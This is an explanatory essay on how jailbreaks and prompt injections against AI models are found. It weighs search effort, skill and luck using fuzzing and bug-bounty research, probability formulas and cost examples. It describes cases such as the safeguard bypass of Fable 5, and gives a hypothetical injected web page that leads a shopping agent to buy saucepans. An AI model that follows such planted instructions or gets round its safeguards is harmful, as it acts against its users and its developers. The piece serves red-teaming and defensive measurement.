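# Search effort versus skill in finding jailbreaks and other weaknesses in AI models

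## How weaknesses in AI models are found

Companies that build AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and usually add filters that check what users send and what the model returns. People keep finding inputs that get past these defenses, both by hand and by using other AI models to search for them. The companies want to learn of such inputs before criminals do, so they assign staff to the search, hire experts, offer rewards to outsiders and buy computing time. How they should divide the money among these depends on how far successful attacks result from knowing what to try, making many attempts, or luck.

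A single find, even a famous one, seldom shows whether search effort or skill was responsible. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Three days later, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had prompted it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the model off for everyone until July 1. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that the find was minor because several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Techzine, citing Moussouris, a founder of bug bounty programs who says she has read the underlying report, called the technique surprisingly simple.

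Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, but Amazon's researchers still got past the safeguards with a simple technique. Their success could reflect skill, effort or luck, because Anthropic's account doesn't include how many other techniques they tried first. The technique's simplicity doesn't rule out skill, since an expert's main advantage may be knowing which simple technique to try.

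### The vocabulary

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a company wants its cooking assistant to discuss only vegetarian food. Any message that gets the assistant to give a recipe for roast chicken would be a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks are narrow and would work only for the chicken. A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as a prompt that gets the recipe for whatever meat dish the user inserts. What counts as "most" differs from study to study. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, which are AI models that act as filters and are trained on examples generated from a written set of rules. It gave the attackers ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail.

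In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. For example, a cook asks an assistant to find a soup recipe, and a page it opens contains a hidden instruction to order a set of saucepans. The problem has grown as companies let agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing and buying, work on the open web. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes how an attacker might plant such text on a scam website or in a forum.

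*Red-teaming* means attacking a system in its owner's interest to find weaknesses, including ones that aren't jailbreaks. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. Testers found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, which OpenAI had not intended.

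The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, requests or scenarios on which an attack works. The rate depends heavily on which of these a study counts. If a tester asks the cooking assistant for twenty meat dishes, once each, and gets five recipes, the rate is 25% of requests. If the tester asks for each dish fifty times and counts a dish as a success when any of the fifty tries works, the rate might be 90%, though neither the assistant nor the wording has changed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mismatch in published work. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against one of Meta's Llama 2 models, and that a rival method succeeded on 31%. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. Success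 rates are more informative when both are counted the same way, as when Anthropic reported that its first constitutional classifiers cut the share of attacks that got through from 86% to 4.4%.

### How a model's weakness differs from a software bug

Security engineers' methods for finding and counting bugs in ordinary software are hard to apply directly to AI models, partly because a model's output varies from run to run. Except for some bugs that depend on timing, an ordinary program in a given state does the same thing each time it gets the same input. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a message nine times and then answer it. Anyone who pays for findings therefore has to decide how often an attack must work to count. OpenAI's bounty program for safety problems, which opened in March, requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI,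 2026).

Because of this randomness, an input that usually fails can still succeed if it is tried enough times. If it has probability *p* of working on any one try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of *p* = 0.01, where 392 tries produce at least one success with probability 0.98. A beginner who keeps trying a poor prompt can therefore get the same harmful output as an expert with a good one, and nobody who sees only the output can tell which of them produced it.

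Success also comes in degrees. A program either crashes or doesn't, but a model that stops refusing may give a full and accurate answer, a vague one or a wrong one, and someone has to decide which of these count as successes. In large tests this is often done by another model, called a judge, which can make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each comply with half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and one system wrongly looks safer. The test requests can be questionable too. In a published set of ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, the same researchers found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that broke no rule.

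In February 2025 Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for other firms, challenged the public to get past Anthropic's constitutional classifiers on eight levels of questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists four winning teams, which shared $55,000. One team had a universal jailbreak, another had one that the organizers classed as "borderline-universal", and the other two passed all the levels with several separate jailbreaks.

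Weaknesses in models are also harder to repair than bugs in ordinary code. When a programmer adds a missing check to a piece of code, the fix works for every input that exploited the gap, although similar gaps may remain elsewhere. A model has no single line of code to correct, so its developers can only train it, or the filters around it, on examples of the attack and hope that the training carries over to similar attacks. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company also wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. A reworded version of a blocked technique may still work, and the tester must then judge whether it is a second flaw or the first one again. Counting a model's flaws requires many such judgments, so two careful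 people could arrive at quite different totals.

### Who searches, and what they are paid for

Company staff usually test a model first. They know it best, can test versions that outsiders will never see, and are paid whether or not they find anything. According to Ahmad and colleagues, internal teams at OpenAI generally set the first testing priorities, and outside testers then refine or widen them.

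Outside testers are often contracted experts. Some know how to attack software, and others are experts in a subject. For example, OpenAI had scientists test how its o1 models handled protocols for biological experiments. Contracts pay for the testers' time and knowledge, so a week in which they find nothing can cost as much as a productive one. Some companies specialize in this work, including Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It runs private sessions in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no guardrails.

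Bounty hunters earn money only when they find something. Anthropic has offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. After the June 2026 episode, it also opened a HackerOne program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which the company covers in occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk.

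Contest entrants also go unpaid unless they succeed, and they compete for limited prize money. Gray Swan's prompt injection contest in the fall of 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contests attract people a company might never have thought to hire. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the best performer on the firm's original contest platform, which opened in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. He added that attacking agents now takes considerably more technical expertise than attacking chatbots did then, and that fewer people are able and willing to try.

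Government institutes test models at public expense and are valuable mainly because they are independent of the companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original and revised safeguards on Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has promised such institutes earlier access to its models and safeguards so they can test them before release.

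An *automated attacker* is a program or model that proposes attacks, checks the results and tries again without human help. Running it takes computing time, and developers train it with a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a reward with one part for success and another for how much an attack differs from earlier ones. OpenAI added the second part because automated attackers at the time could generate many attacks but tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that failed. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this may no longer be true.

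How people are paid affects what others can learn from their work. Employers can ask salaried staff to log every failed attempt, but bounty hunters have little reason to write up weeks of work that found nothing. The 2025 classifier challenge is useful partly because its organizers could measure activity across all participants. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions, and four teams were paid.

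### Two older fields with longer records

*Fuzzing* is testing software by running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. A basic fuzzer takes a valid file, changes some of it at random, and checks whether a program crashes when it opens the file. More advanced fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reached, and build new inputs from the ones that reached new code. Designing a fuzzer takes skill, but it then runs unaided and counts every attempt. This makes fuzzing about as close as anyone has come to measuring search effort separately from skill, and researchers have used it to work out how many more runs it takes to find each additional bug. It is less clear how well their results apply to AI models, since a crash is much easier to recognize than a harmful answer.

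A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report. Many people with very different abilities search the same target, so the payment records can help show whether a crowd finds more than a few experts would. OpenAI's bounty for ordinary security flaws opened in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 reported flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The top reward in that program was then $100,000, against $7,500 in the new safety program, as Quinn reported. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the company has since raised its security rewards and begun to pay extra for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration of a bug helps engineers fix it. A company has good reason to pay for quality when reports take little effort to produce. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty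 into a public and a private scheme in July 2026, after what Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, calls a flood of machine-written submissions.

### What a tester with a fixed budget needs to know

Ahmad and colleagues list the time and money it takes among the limits of red-teaming with outside experts, and note that organizations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale. Such an organization has to choose between kinds of searcher, and the best choice depends on costs and success rates that it rarely knows. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated attempt costs $1 and works one time in 1,000, while an expert's attempt costs $20 and works one time in 100. A success then costs an average of $1,000 with automation and $2,000 with the expert. If the expert's attempts work one time in 25 instead, the expert's cost per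 success falls to $500, and the expert becomes the better choice. This comparison leaves out how varied the successes are. If all the automated successes are versions of one trick, the second $1,000 buys a flaw that the tester already knows about. If luck plays a large part, it also makes sense to hire several searchers who work independently, since any one of them may be unlucky.

The same arithmetic applies to a test that finds nothing. In the example, there is about a 37% chance that all 1,000 automated attempts fail even though the weakness exists. The developer therefore learns little from a tester who reports only that the attempts failed, without estimating how likely each was to succeed.

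Effort and skill also affect how serious a known jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and two of its four criteria cover effort and skill. A jailbreak scores lower on one if turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries, and lower on the other if obtaining it takes specialist knowledge. To apply the scale, a developer needs to know how much work and expertise the jailbreak required, as well as what the model produced.

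## Effort, coverage, skill and luck told apart

The formula for retrying one prompt, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, also gives the chance that a whole search succeeds at least once. Here an attempt is one input sent once, *N* is the number of attempts on a model, and *p* is the chance that each attempt works.

*Search effort* is *N*, or the resources used to reach it, such as hours, computation or money. *Skill* is whatever gives one searcher a higher *p* than another against the same target. A skilled person may think of better ideas or word the same idea so that it works more often. *Luck* is the spread in results among searchers with the same *N* and *p*.

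Among many equally skilled experts, each with a 2% chance of success per attempt (*p* = 0.02), the average expert needs 50 attempts. But about one in ten will succeed within the first five, and about one in ten will still have nothing after 114. Someone who watched one fast expert and one slow one would probably conclude that the fast one was more skilled.

*Coverage* is how much of the range of possible attacks someone has tried. The formula has no symbol for it, because it assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) defines coverage exactly for ordinary programs. It divides a program's possible inputs into groups whose members either all trigger the same error or all trigger none. Testing one input therefore shows how the whole group behaves, and coverage is the share of all inputs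 that lie in groups tested so far. This works only if a program always responds to an input in the same way. Language models don't, so coverage of a model is usually a rough judgment about how many different techniques someone has tried.

Which attacker looks better can depend on whether effort is measured in attempts or hours. Suppose an expert makes five attempts an hour, each with a probability of success *p* = 0.02, and a program makes 3,600 an hour with *p* = 0.0001. The expert is 200 times as likely to succeed on each attempt, but averages one success every ten hours, while the program averages about one every three hours.

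Real searchers also learn as they go, so effort can build skill and *p* can change during a search. The chance of at least one success is then one minus the product of the chances of failing on each attempt, given that all the earlier ones failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a product of this kind for requests that differ in how often they work. If a beginner starts at *p* = 0.001 and doubles it after every hundred failures, they reach an even chance of success after about 300 attempts, instead of the 693 they would need if *p* stayed at 0.001.

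### A novice, an expert and a crowd

As an invented example, suppose each attempt against a model has probability *p* = 0.001 of succeeding for a novice and *p* = 0.02 for an expert. Reaching a chance *s* of at least one success takes log(1 − *s*) / log(1 − *p*) attempts, so for a 50% chance the novice needs about 693 attempts and the expert about 34.

Suppose 500 novices make ten attempts each, while one expert makes 50. Each novice has only a 1% chance of succeeding in ten attempts, but the chance that at least one novice succeeds is 99.3%, compared with 64% for the expert. Each novice attempt is one-twentieth as likely to succeed as an expert attempt, but the novices make 100 times as many. The expert would need about 248 attempts to match the novices' combined chance of success.

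The crowd is the better purchase if its cost per success, which is the cost per attempt divided by *p*, is lower than the expert's. With these numbers, an expert's attempt is worth up to 20 times the price of a novice's. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, similarly divides the average effort spent per request by the share of requests on which the attack worked. The effort spent on failures has to be included because failed attacks take effort too.

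*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, compares two example automated searchers. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a searcher that has a 10% chance per attempt needs 29 attempts, and one that has a 2% chance needs 149. If the weaker searcher's attempts each cost a tenth as much as the stronger one's, it reaches 95% for about half the money. If they cost 1.6 times as much, it needs more than eight times the money.

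Böhme and Paul found the same kind of trade-off in software testing. They compared random testing, which may test the same group of inputs repeatedly, with an ideal systematic tester that never tests a group twice. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to cover 90% of a program's inputs, the systematic tester must take less than 41 milliseconds per test, or random testing is expected to reach the goal first. In their simulations, the systematic tester sometimes had to be much faster than that.

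Skill can also make a search cheaper without making any single attempt more likely to work. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the testing organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. Checking a candidate properly takes about a hundred requests. A sensible attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. For chemical weapons requests to SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, this screen cut the estimated cost from $719 to $102.

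### When no amount of effort helps

Suppose the vegetarian cooking assistant gives its roast chicken recipe only when asked in a nineteenth-century shorthand that none of the novices knows. Their *p* is now zero, and 1 − (1 − 0)^*N* is zero for every *N*, so even five million novices would fail. An expert who knows the shorthand and still has *p* = 0.02 has the same 64% chance as before.

A very low probability is different in principle, although it can feel the same to the person searching. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the example of a program that does something special only if a certain 32-bit number equals 42. A random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. At 10 milliseconds per guess, it takes almost a year to reach an even chance of success. A programmer who has read the code types 42 and succeeds on the first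 try. More or faster computers would eventually be enough for the random guesser, but they wouldn't help the novices with the shorthand.

The zero describes a particular searcher facing a particular model, but the model's own chance of giving a harmful answer is often above zero. Jones and colleagues sampled many responses to the same requests and found that a request the model nearly always refuses can still sometimes produce useful instructions. Wolf (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved within a theoretical framework that if a model has any chance of showing some behavior, there are prompts that bring it out, and longer prompts can do so more reliably. Training that makes a behavior rarer without removing it therefore leaves prompts that can bring it out. A searcher who would never think of writing those prompts can still have no chance of success.

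Failed attempts alone can't show whether a searcher's *p* is low or zero. A run of 1,000 failures has a 99.9% chance of happening if *p* is one in a million and a 100% chance if *p* is zero. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves more generally that, for any fixed number of attempts, there is a nonzero success probability so small that the results look almost the same as if it were zero.

An average success rate doesn't show how many tasks have no chance of success, either. The same paper compares two sets of tasks on which a searcher succeeds 10% of the time on average. In the first set, every task has some chance of success, so the searcher solves practically all of them with enough attempts. In the second, 47% of the tasks have no chance, so the searcher never solves more than 53%. After ten attempts per task the difference is still small, with about 52% of the first set solved and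 46% of the second.

More attempts are a reasonable response to a low probability of success, but a zero probability requires someone with different knowledge. A crowd can also supply that person. If one novice in 200 knows the shorthand, a crowd of 500 has a 92% chance of including at least one who does. The crowd is useful because its members know different things, and ten more attempts from each of the members who don't know the shorthand would add nothing.

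### Cases that strain the definitions

If an expert spends a month writing a program that generates attacks, and a hundred people who know nothing about the subject run it, they will all have roughly the same *p*, possibly a high one. Comparing them with each other would show no difference in skill, while comparing them with people who lack the program would show a large one. Both results are correct because the program contains the expert's skill.

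Skill stored in a program is paid for once, however many times the program is used. Suppose an expert's month of work on the program costs $20,000, and each attempt with it costs ten cents and works one time in 1,000. The first success costs $20,100 on average, but over 1,000 successes the average falls to $120. Someone who sees only the later bills could easily think that cheap computing time produced all the successes by itself.

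Fuzzers often contain knowledge of this kind. The fuzzing survey describes a tool called MutaGen, which tests programs that read a certain file format. Random data almost never forms a valid file, so the program being tested rejects it early. MutaGen instead takes a program that writes the format and alters how it runs, which produces files that are only slightly wrong. Whoever wrote the file-writing program did most of the hard thinking, perhaps years earlier and with no interest in finding bugs.

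In the FAR.AI study, random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58 each. Timm and colleagues note that their cost estimates are for an attacker who already has their tools, including 67 attack techniques that the team took mostly from public sources, adapted and tested. An attacker starting from nothing would have to do or buy that work first, so $58 is too low an estimate for most people.

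Publishing a jailbreak template raises *p* for everyone who reads it and shrinks the differences between searchers, even though finding the technique may have taken a great deal of skill. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, collected 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers. Each is a fixed template, in some cases with a cipher, so applying it to a new request takes no further ingenuity. The higher *p* may not last, since companies patch prompts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well for that reason, and built their own versions of the underlying ideas. Skill matters again once a company has patched the exact wording, because someone has to adapt the idea.

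Luck is hardest to see in a large contest. Suppose 5,000 equally skilled people enter one, and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking the model. About five will succeed, and each can give a convincing explanation of how they did it. If those five enter a second contest with the same odds, the chance that any of them wins again is only about 0.5%, so a repeat win would be good evidence that the entrants weren't equally skilled after all. *Chance*, the American Statistical Association's magazine, describes the same principle in games such as roulette, where a gambler's results settle toward the average over repeated play and the luck disappears. One round of the 2025 classifier challenge, with four winning teams among 339 participants, can't show how much of the winners' success was luck.

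Another test compares people with random choices. Getty, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Luck and the Law*, studied fantasy sports, in which players pick imaginary teams of real athletes and score points based on how those athletes perform. According to MIT's *Study: There's real skill in fantasy sports*, the researchers had an algorithm generate random teams that obeyed the rules, and ran hundreds of thousands of games. The human players beat the random teams, so at least some of them had skill. An equivalent test for jailbreaks would give a person and a random generator the same target and number of attempts.

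Someone can make many attempts with hardly any coverage. Suppose one idea in 50 always gets past a model's safeguards and the rest never do, however they are worded. A person who tries 50 ideas chosen at random has a 64% chance of success, while a person who picks one at random and rewords it 50 times has a 2% chance. Both make 50 attempts and have *p* = 0.02 on the first, but the second person's attempts all succeed or fail together. Rewording can sometimes help more than this, because a model's response can depend on details of wording. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) fitted a model of repeated attacks to small open models. In it, each new variation gets a new chance, though sampling a few responses to each can use computation more efficiently.

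Near-duplicates also distort a count of successes. Timm and colleagues give the example of two models, each with ten working jailbreaks. If one model's ten are all variations on a single technique and the other's use ten different techniques, the second model is more exposed. Their cost estimate therefore corrects for shared techniques among the successful jailbreaks.

### The argument from counts

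People who favor large crowds or automated search can point to the totals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of the flaws on record came from people or programs that made a great many attempts.
2. If one way of searching found most of the flaws, it is the better way of searching.
3. What sets these searchers apart is their volume.
4. So volume matters more than skill, and a tester should pay for volume.

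The opening premise may well be true of a particular program. In the invented example, the 500 novices together average five successful attempts and the expert averages one, so the novices get five-sixths of the credit.

The argument first fails when it infers better searching from finding most of the flaws, because it ignores how many attempts each side made. The novices made 5,000 attempts and succeeded five times, while the expert made 50 and succeeded once. If the expert had also made 5,000 attempts, the expected number of successes would have been 100. The total depends on both the number of attempts, *N*, and the chance that each one succeeds, *p*, so nobody can work out either from the total alone.

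Differences in search effort can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One attack rephrases a request repeatedly, and the other sets it inside a science fiction story. When rephrasing was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the story only one, rephrasing had a success rate 32 percentage points higher. When each attack was allowed at most five responses, the story was ahead by 50 points. For that second comparison, the researchers also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. Readers can't detect this problem from the usual attack success rate, which *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes counts a broken request as one success whether the attack used a single query or its whole budget.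 That paper proposes a score that falls as an attack takes more steps.

Ignoring the number of attempts can also make skill look more important than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, and sent each one 50 times to a Llama 2 model set to give highly varied responses. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries per request. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the success credited to the jailbreak method may have come from repeated tries.

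The claim that volume sets these searchers apart has a different weakness, because it leaves out who built the tools. If a fuzzer finds 1,000 bugs, they all count as finds by automated search, although a cruder fuzzer on the same computer might have found very few. Comparing totals in the FAR.AI study also understates skill, even though the expert's total was higher. Against Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations of techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks, and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer produced 385. The totals differ by a factor of six, but the success rates, 6.3% and 77% of combinations, differ by a factor of twelve. Even the difference in rates may understate what skill contributed, since the random combinations drew on the same techniques, which the team had selected and adapted.

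The conclusion also concerns a different question from the premises. A tester deciding what to buy needs to know how much the next success will cost from each kind of searcher. To work that out, the tester needs the number of attempts (including failures), the cost of each attempt, and the cost of any tool that isn't already paid for. Volume may still be the better purchase. In the invented example, it is better if the novices can find the flaw at all and each of their attempts costs less than a twentieth of the expert's.

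## Why each new flaw costs more than the last

To compare a crowd with an expert, a tester needs to know how much effort the next success will take. The easy flaws tend to turn up first, so later ones usually take more effort to find. Researchers have measured this most closely for fuzzers.

### How a fuzzer works

The basic kind of fuzzer randomly damages valid files, called seeds, and uses no information about the program's code. Engineers call it a black-box mutational fuzzer.

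Many crashes have the same cause, so a second tool sorts them into distinct bugs, usually by comparing which functions the program was running when it crashed. In *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, Zhao and Liu (2016) made 60,000 fuzzing runs on several Linux programs and got about 4,000 crashes, which came from 363 distinct bugs. That is an average of eleven crashes per bug, but a few bugs caused a large share of the crashes and most caused only a handful.

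The more advanced kind, a grey-box fuzzer, tracks which code each input reaches. It keeps any input that reaches new code as an extra seed, so a file that happens to pass the program's first check can become the starting point for one that passes the second.

### The discovery curve

Suppose each input from a black-box fuzzer has probability *q*ᵢ of hitting flaw *i*. The chance of hitting that flaw at least once in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *q*ᵢ)^*n*, the same formula as for retrying one prompt. Adding up these chances over all the flaws gives the expected number of distinct flaws found:

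*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *q*ᵢ)^*n*]

The discovery curve is *S*(*n*) plotted against *n*, and its shape depends on how much the flaws' probabilities differ. The table compares two invented programs with six flaws each. In one, every flaw has a probability of one in 1,000. In the other, the probabilities are one in ten, one in 100 and so on down to one in a million.

| Inputs | Expected finds, equal probabilities | Expected finds, spread probabilities |
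|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 6.0 | 4.7 |

If a fuzzer is equally likely to hit each flaw, it finds them all in a burst and then finds nothing more. If the probabilities are spread out, with one flaw in each tenfold range, each tenfold increase in effort adds about one flaw. After *n* inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly hit any flaw whose probability per input is well above 1/*n* and has probably missed any whose probability is well below it. Going from 1,000 inputs to 10,000 therefore mostly adds flaws with probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. If each tenfold range contains about the same number of flaws, the number found grows with the logarithm of the effort until none are left.

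*Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a two-part post by a Microsoft data scientist, derives the same curve and lists the conditions under which it holds. The program, the fuzzer and the definition of a distinct bug must stay the same. Earlier results must have little or no effect on the chances of later ones. No bug can be so easy to find that about 10% of inputs hit it. The post mentions an earlier Microsoft project in which testers ran one fuzzer for 27 million inputs without the curve flattening.

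Even a flat fuzzing curve doesn't show that a program has no flaws left. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that each have a one in 1,000 chance of being triggered by a random input, and another 100 that each have a one in 100 million chance. After 10,000 inputs, the fuzzer has found practically all of the first group and the curve is flat. The data look the same as they would if the program had no other flaws, yet 100 million more inputs would turn up about 63 of the second group. The second part of Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* uses a similar case to argue that no method can extrapolate a fuzzing curve beyond a certain distance.

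### What extra machines buy

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured discovery curves for almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time and two popular grey-box fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer. Finding the same flaws in half the time took twice as many machines. But each additional flaw found in the same time multiplied the number of machines needed. If each one doubles that number, a search that starts with one machine needs 32 for the fifth additional flaw and 1,024 for the tenth.

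Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by recording the time of each find in an ordinary run and dividing it by the number of machines, so a flaw that took 64 minutes to find counted as taking 32 machines two minutes. This makes the result about speed true by construction. The result about additional flaws is new information, but about running a fuzzer for longer, not about adding machines. Real machines would do worse, since they would have to keep sharing their seeds. In a preliminary test that ran fuzzers in parallel, 32 grey-box fuzzers that didn't share seeds scaled little better than 32 black-box ones.

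To explain the result, Böhme and Falk simulated a program with 1,000 flaws whose probabilities were spread evenly over 32 doublings. Each doubling of the number of machines found about 31 more flaws until none were left. The researchers offered this as an explanation, not a proof, and noted that the law fails if there is only one flaw or if all flaws are equally likely.

It is less certain that each flaw takes a fixed multiple of the effort needed for the last. One of their tests used 25 programs with one known vulnerability each. Each doubling from 1 to 32 simulated machines found about the same number of additional vulnerabilities. A straight line fitted the results with an R² of 97%, where 100% would be a perfect fit. But a straight line would have fitted those five doublings equally well if finds had grown with the cube root of effort. Under a cube-root law, each flaw still takes more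 effort than the one before, but the multiple shrinks. The eleventh flaw raises the total effort by a third, and the 101st raises it by 3%. The two laws give very different forecasts for a search a thousand times larger, and this test doesn't show which is right.

Some programs fitted neither law. The fuzzer AFL made slower than logarithmic progress on three of six programs that Böhme and Falk tested with it. On another, an XML reader called libxml2, the amount of code it reached jumped. Böhme and Falk kept that run going for three months and found two separate stretches of logarithmic growth.

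Böhme and Falk illustrate their law with a defender and an attacker. Suppose Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and has stopped finding bugs. It then uses 2.5 million machines, 100 times as many, for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would find at most about five more. Böhme and Falk give an attacker with 5 million machines, twice Google's number, a chance of 15% or less of finding one. That seems too low by their own law. Google's 100-fold increase was 6.6 doublings, so it found about 0.75 bugs per doubling. An attacker with twice as many machines as Google should therefore expect to find about 0.75 bugs, which means a better than even chance of finding at least one.

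An attacker can also find flaws that a defender with far more resources has missed. Zhao and Liu simulated a contest in which a software company made 30 times as many fuzzing runs as an attacker using the same fuzzer. The attacker still found an average of two bugs that the company had missed in FFmpeg, a video program. Both sides find the common bugs, but there are many rare ones, and which of those each side finds is largely luck. Zhao and Liu also found no strong link between how often the fuzzer hit a bug and how easily an attacker could exploit it, so bugs that were harder to find weren't reliably less dangerous.

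Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which fuzzes open-source projects continuously, has a much longer record. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) covers about a million of its sessions. Fuzzing detected bugs in 36% of projects in their first session and 20% in their second. The share first fell below 5% in the 26th session and then stayed near a median of 2.19%, even after thousands of sessions. This fits a curve in which the total number of bugs found keeps rising slowly, but programmers keep changing these projects, so some of the later bugs were probably introduced after fuzzing began.

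### How quickly the finds fall off

A discovery curve can also be described by how quickly the rate of new finds falls. In a power law, that rate at time *t* is *C* × *t*^(−*α*), where *C* is the starting rate and the exponent *α* sets how quickly it falls. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses an exponent of about 2 to 4 for simple fuzzing and about 0.4 for all the hunters in a bug bounty program combined. The 0.4 figure comes from an earlier study of bounty reports.

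Integrating the rate gives the total number of finds between times *T*₁ and *T*₂:

*S* = *C* / (1 − *α*) × (*T*₂^(1 − *α*) − *T*₁^(1 − *α*))

If *α* is below 1, the power 1 − *α* is positive, and the total keeps growing as long as the search continues. If *α* is above 1, the power is negative, so *T*₂^(1 − *α*) shrinks toward zero and the total approaches a ceiling. If *α* is exactly 1, the total grows logarithmically, as in Böhme and Falk's law.

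In Lohn and Jackson's model, the bounty crowd starts out finding about six vulnerabilities a week. With an exponent of 0.4, the rate falls to 1.2 a week after a year and to about one every two weeks after ten years. The crowd finds about 97 in the first year and more than 400 in ten years. The fuzzer starts at a rate of about 85 a week, but with an exponent of 3 it finds almost nothing after a few months and would never find more than 43 in total. A real program has a limited number of flaws, so the crowd must eventually run out of them too, but Lohn and Jackson saw no sign of that.

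The fuzzing exponent seems to be a mistake, however. The range of 2 to 4 comes from Zhao and Liu, who instead used it to estimate how quickly the probability of hitting a bug drops from one rank to the next when bugs are ranked from easiest to hardest to hit. With an exponent *α* of 2, for example, the tenth bug is 100 times less likely to be hit than the first. After *n* inputs, a fuzzer has found roughly the bugs with a probability above 1/*n*. The number of these bugs grows as *n*^(1/*α*), so the rate of new finds falls with an exponent of 1 − 1/*α*, which is 0.5 when *α* is 2 and 0.75 when *α* is 4.

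Both corrected exponents are below 1, so simple fuzzing shouldn't stall after a few months either. The crowd still does better, but by a smaller margin. In a long search, doubling the effort raises the crowd's total by about 52%, compared with 19% to 41% for the fuzzer. This comparison is rough because it treats every week as the same amount of effort. That is reasonable for a fuzzer on one machine, but the number of people working on a bounty can change from week to week.

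### When a new fuzzer starts a new curve

The Microsoft post claims that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year, because the probabilities of finding bugs depend more on the fuzzer than on the program. As evidence, it cites the familiar experience of a sophisticated fuzzer apparently exhausting a program, only for someone to find many good new bugs the next day with five lines of Python.

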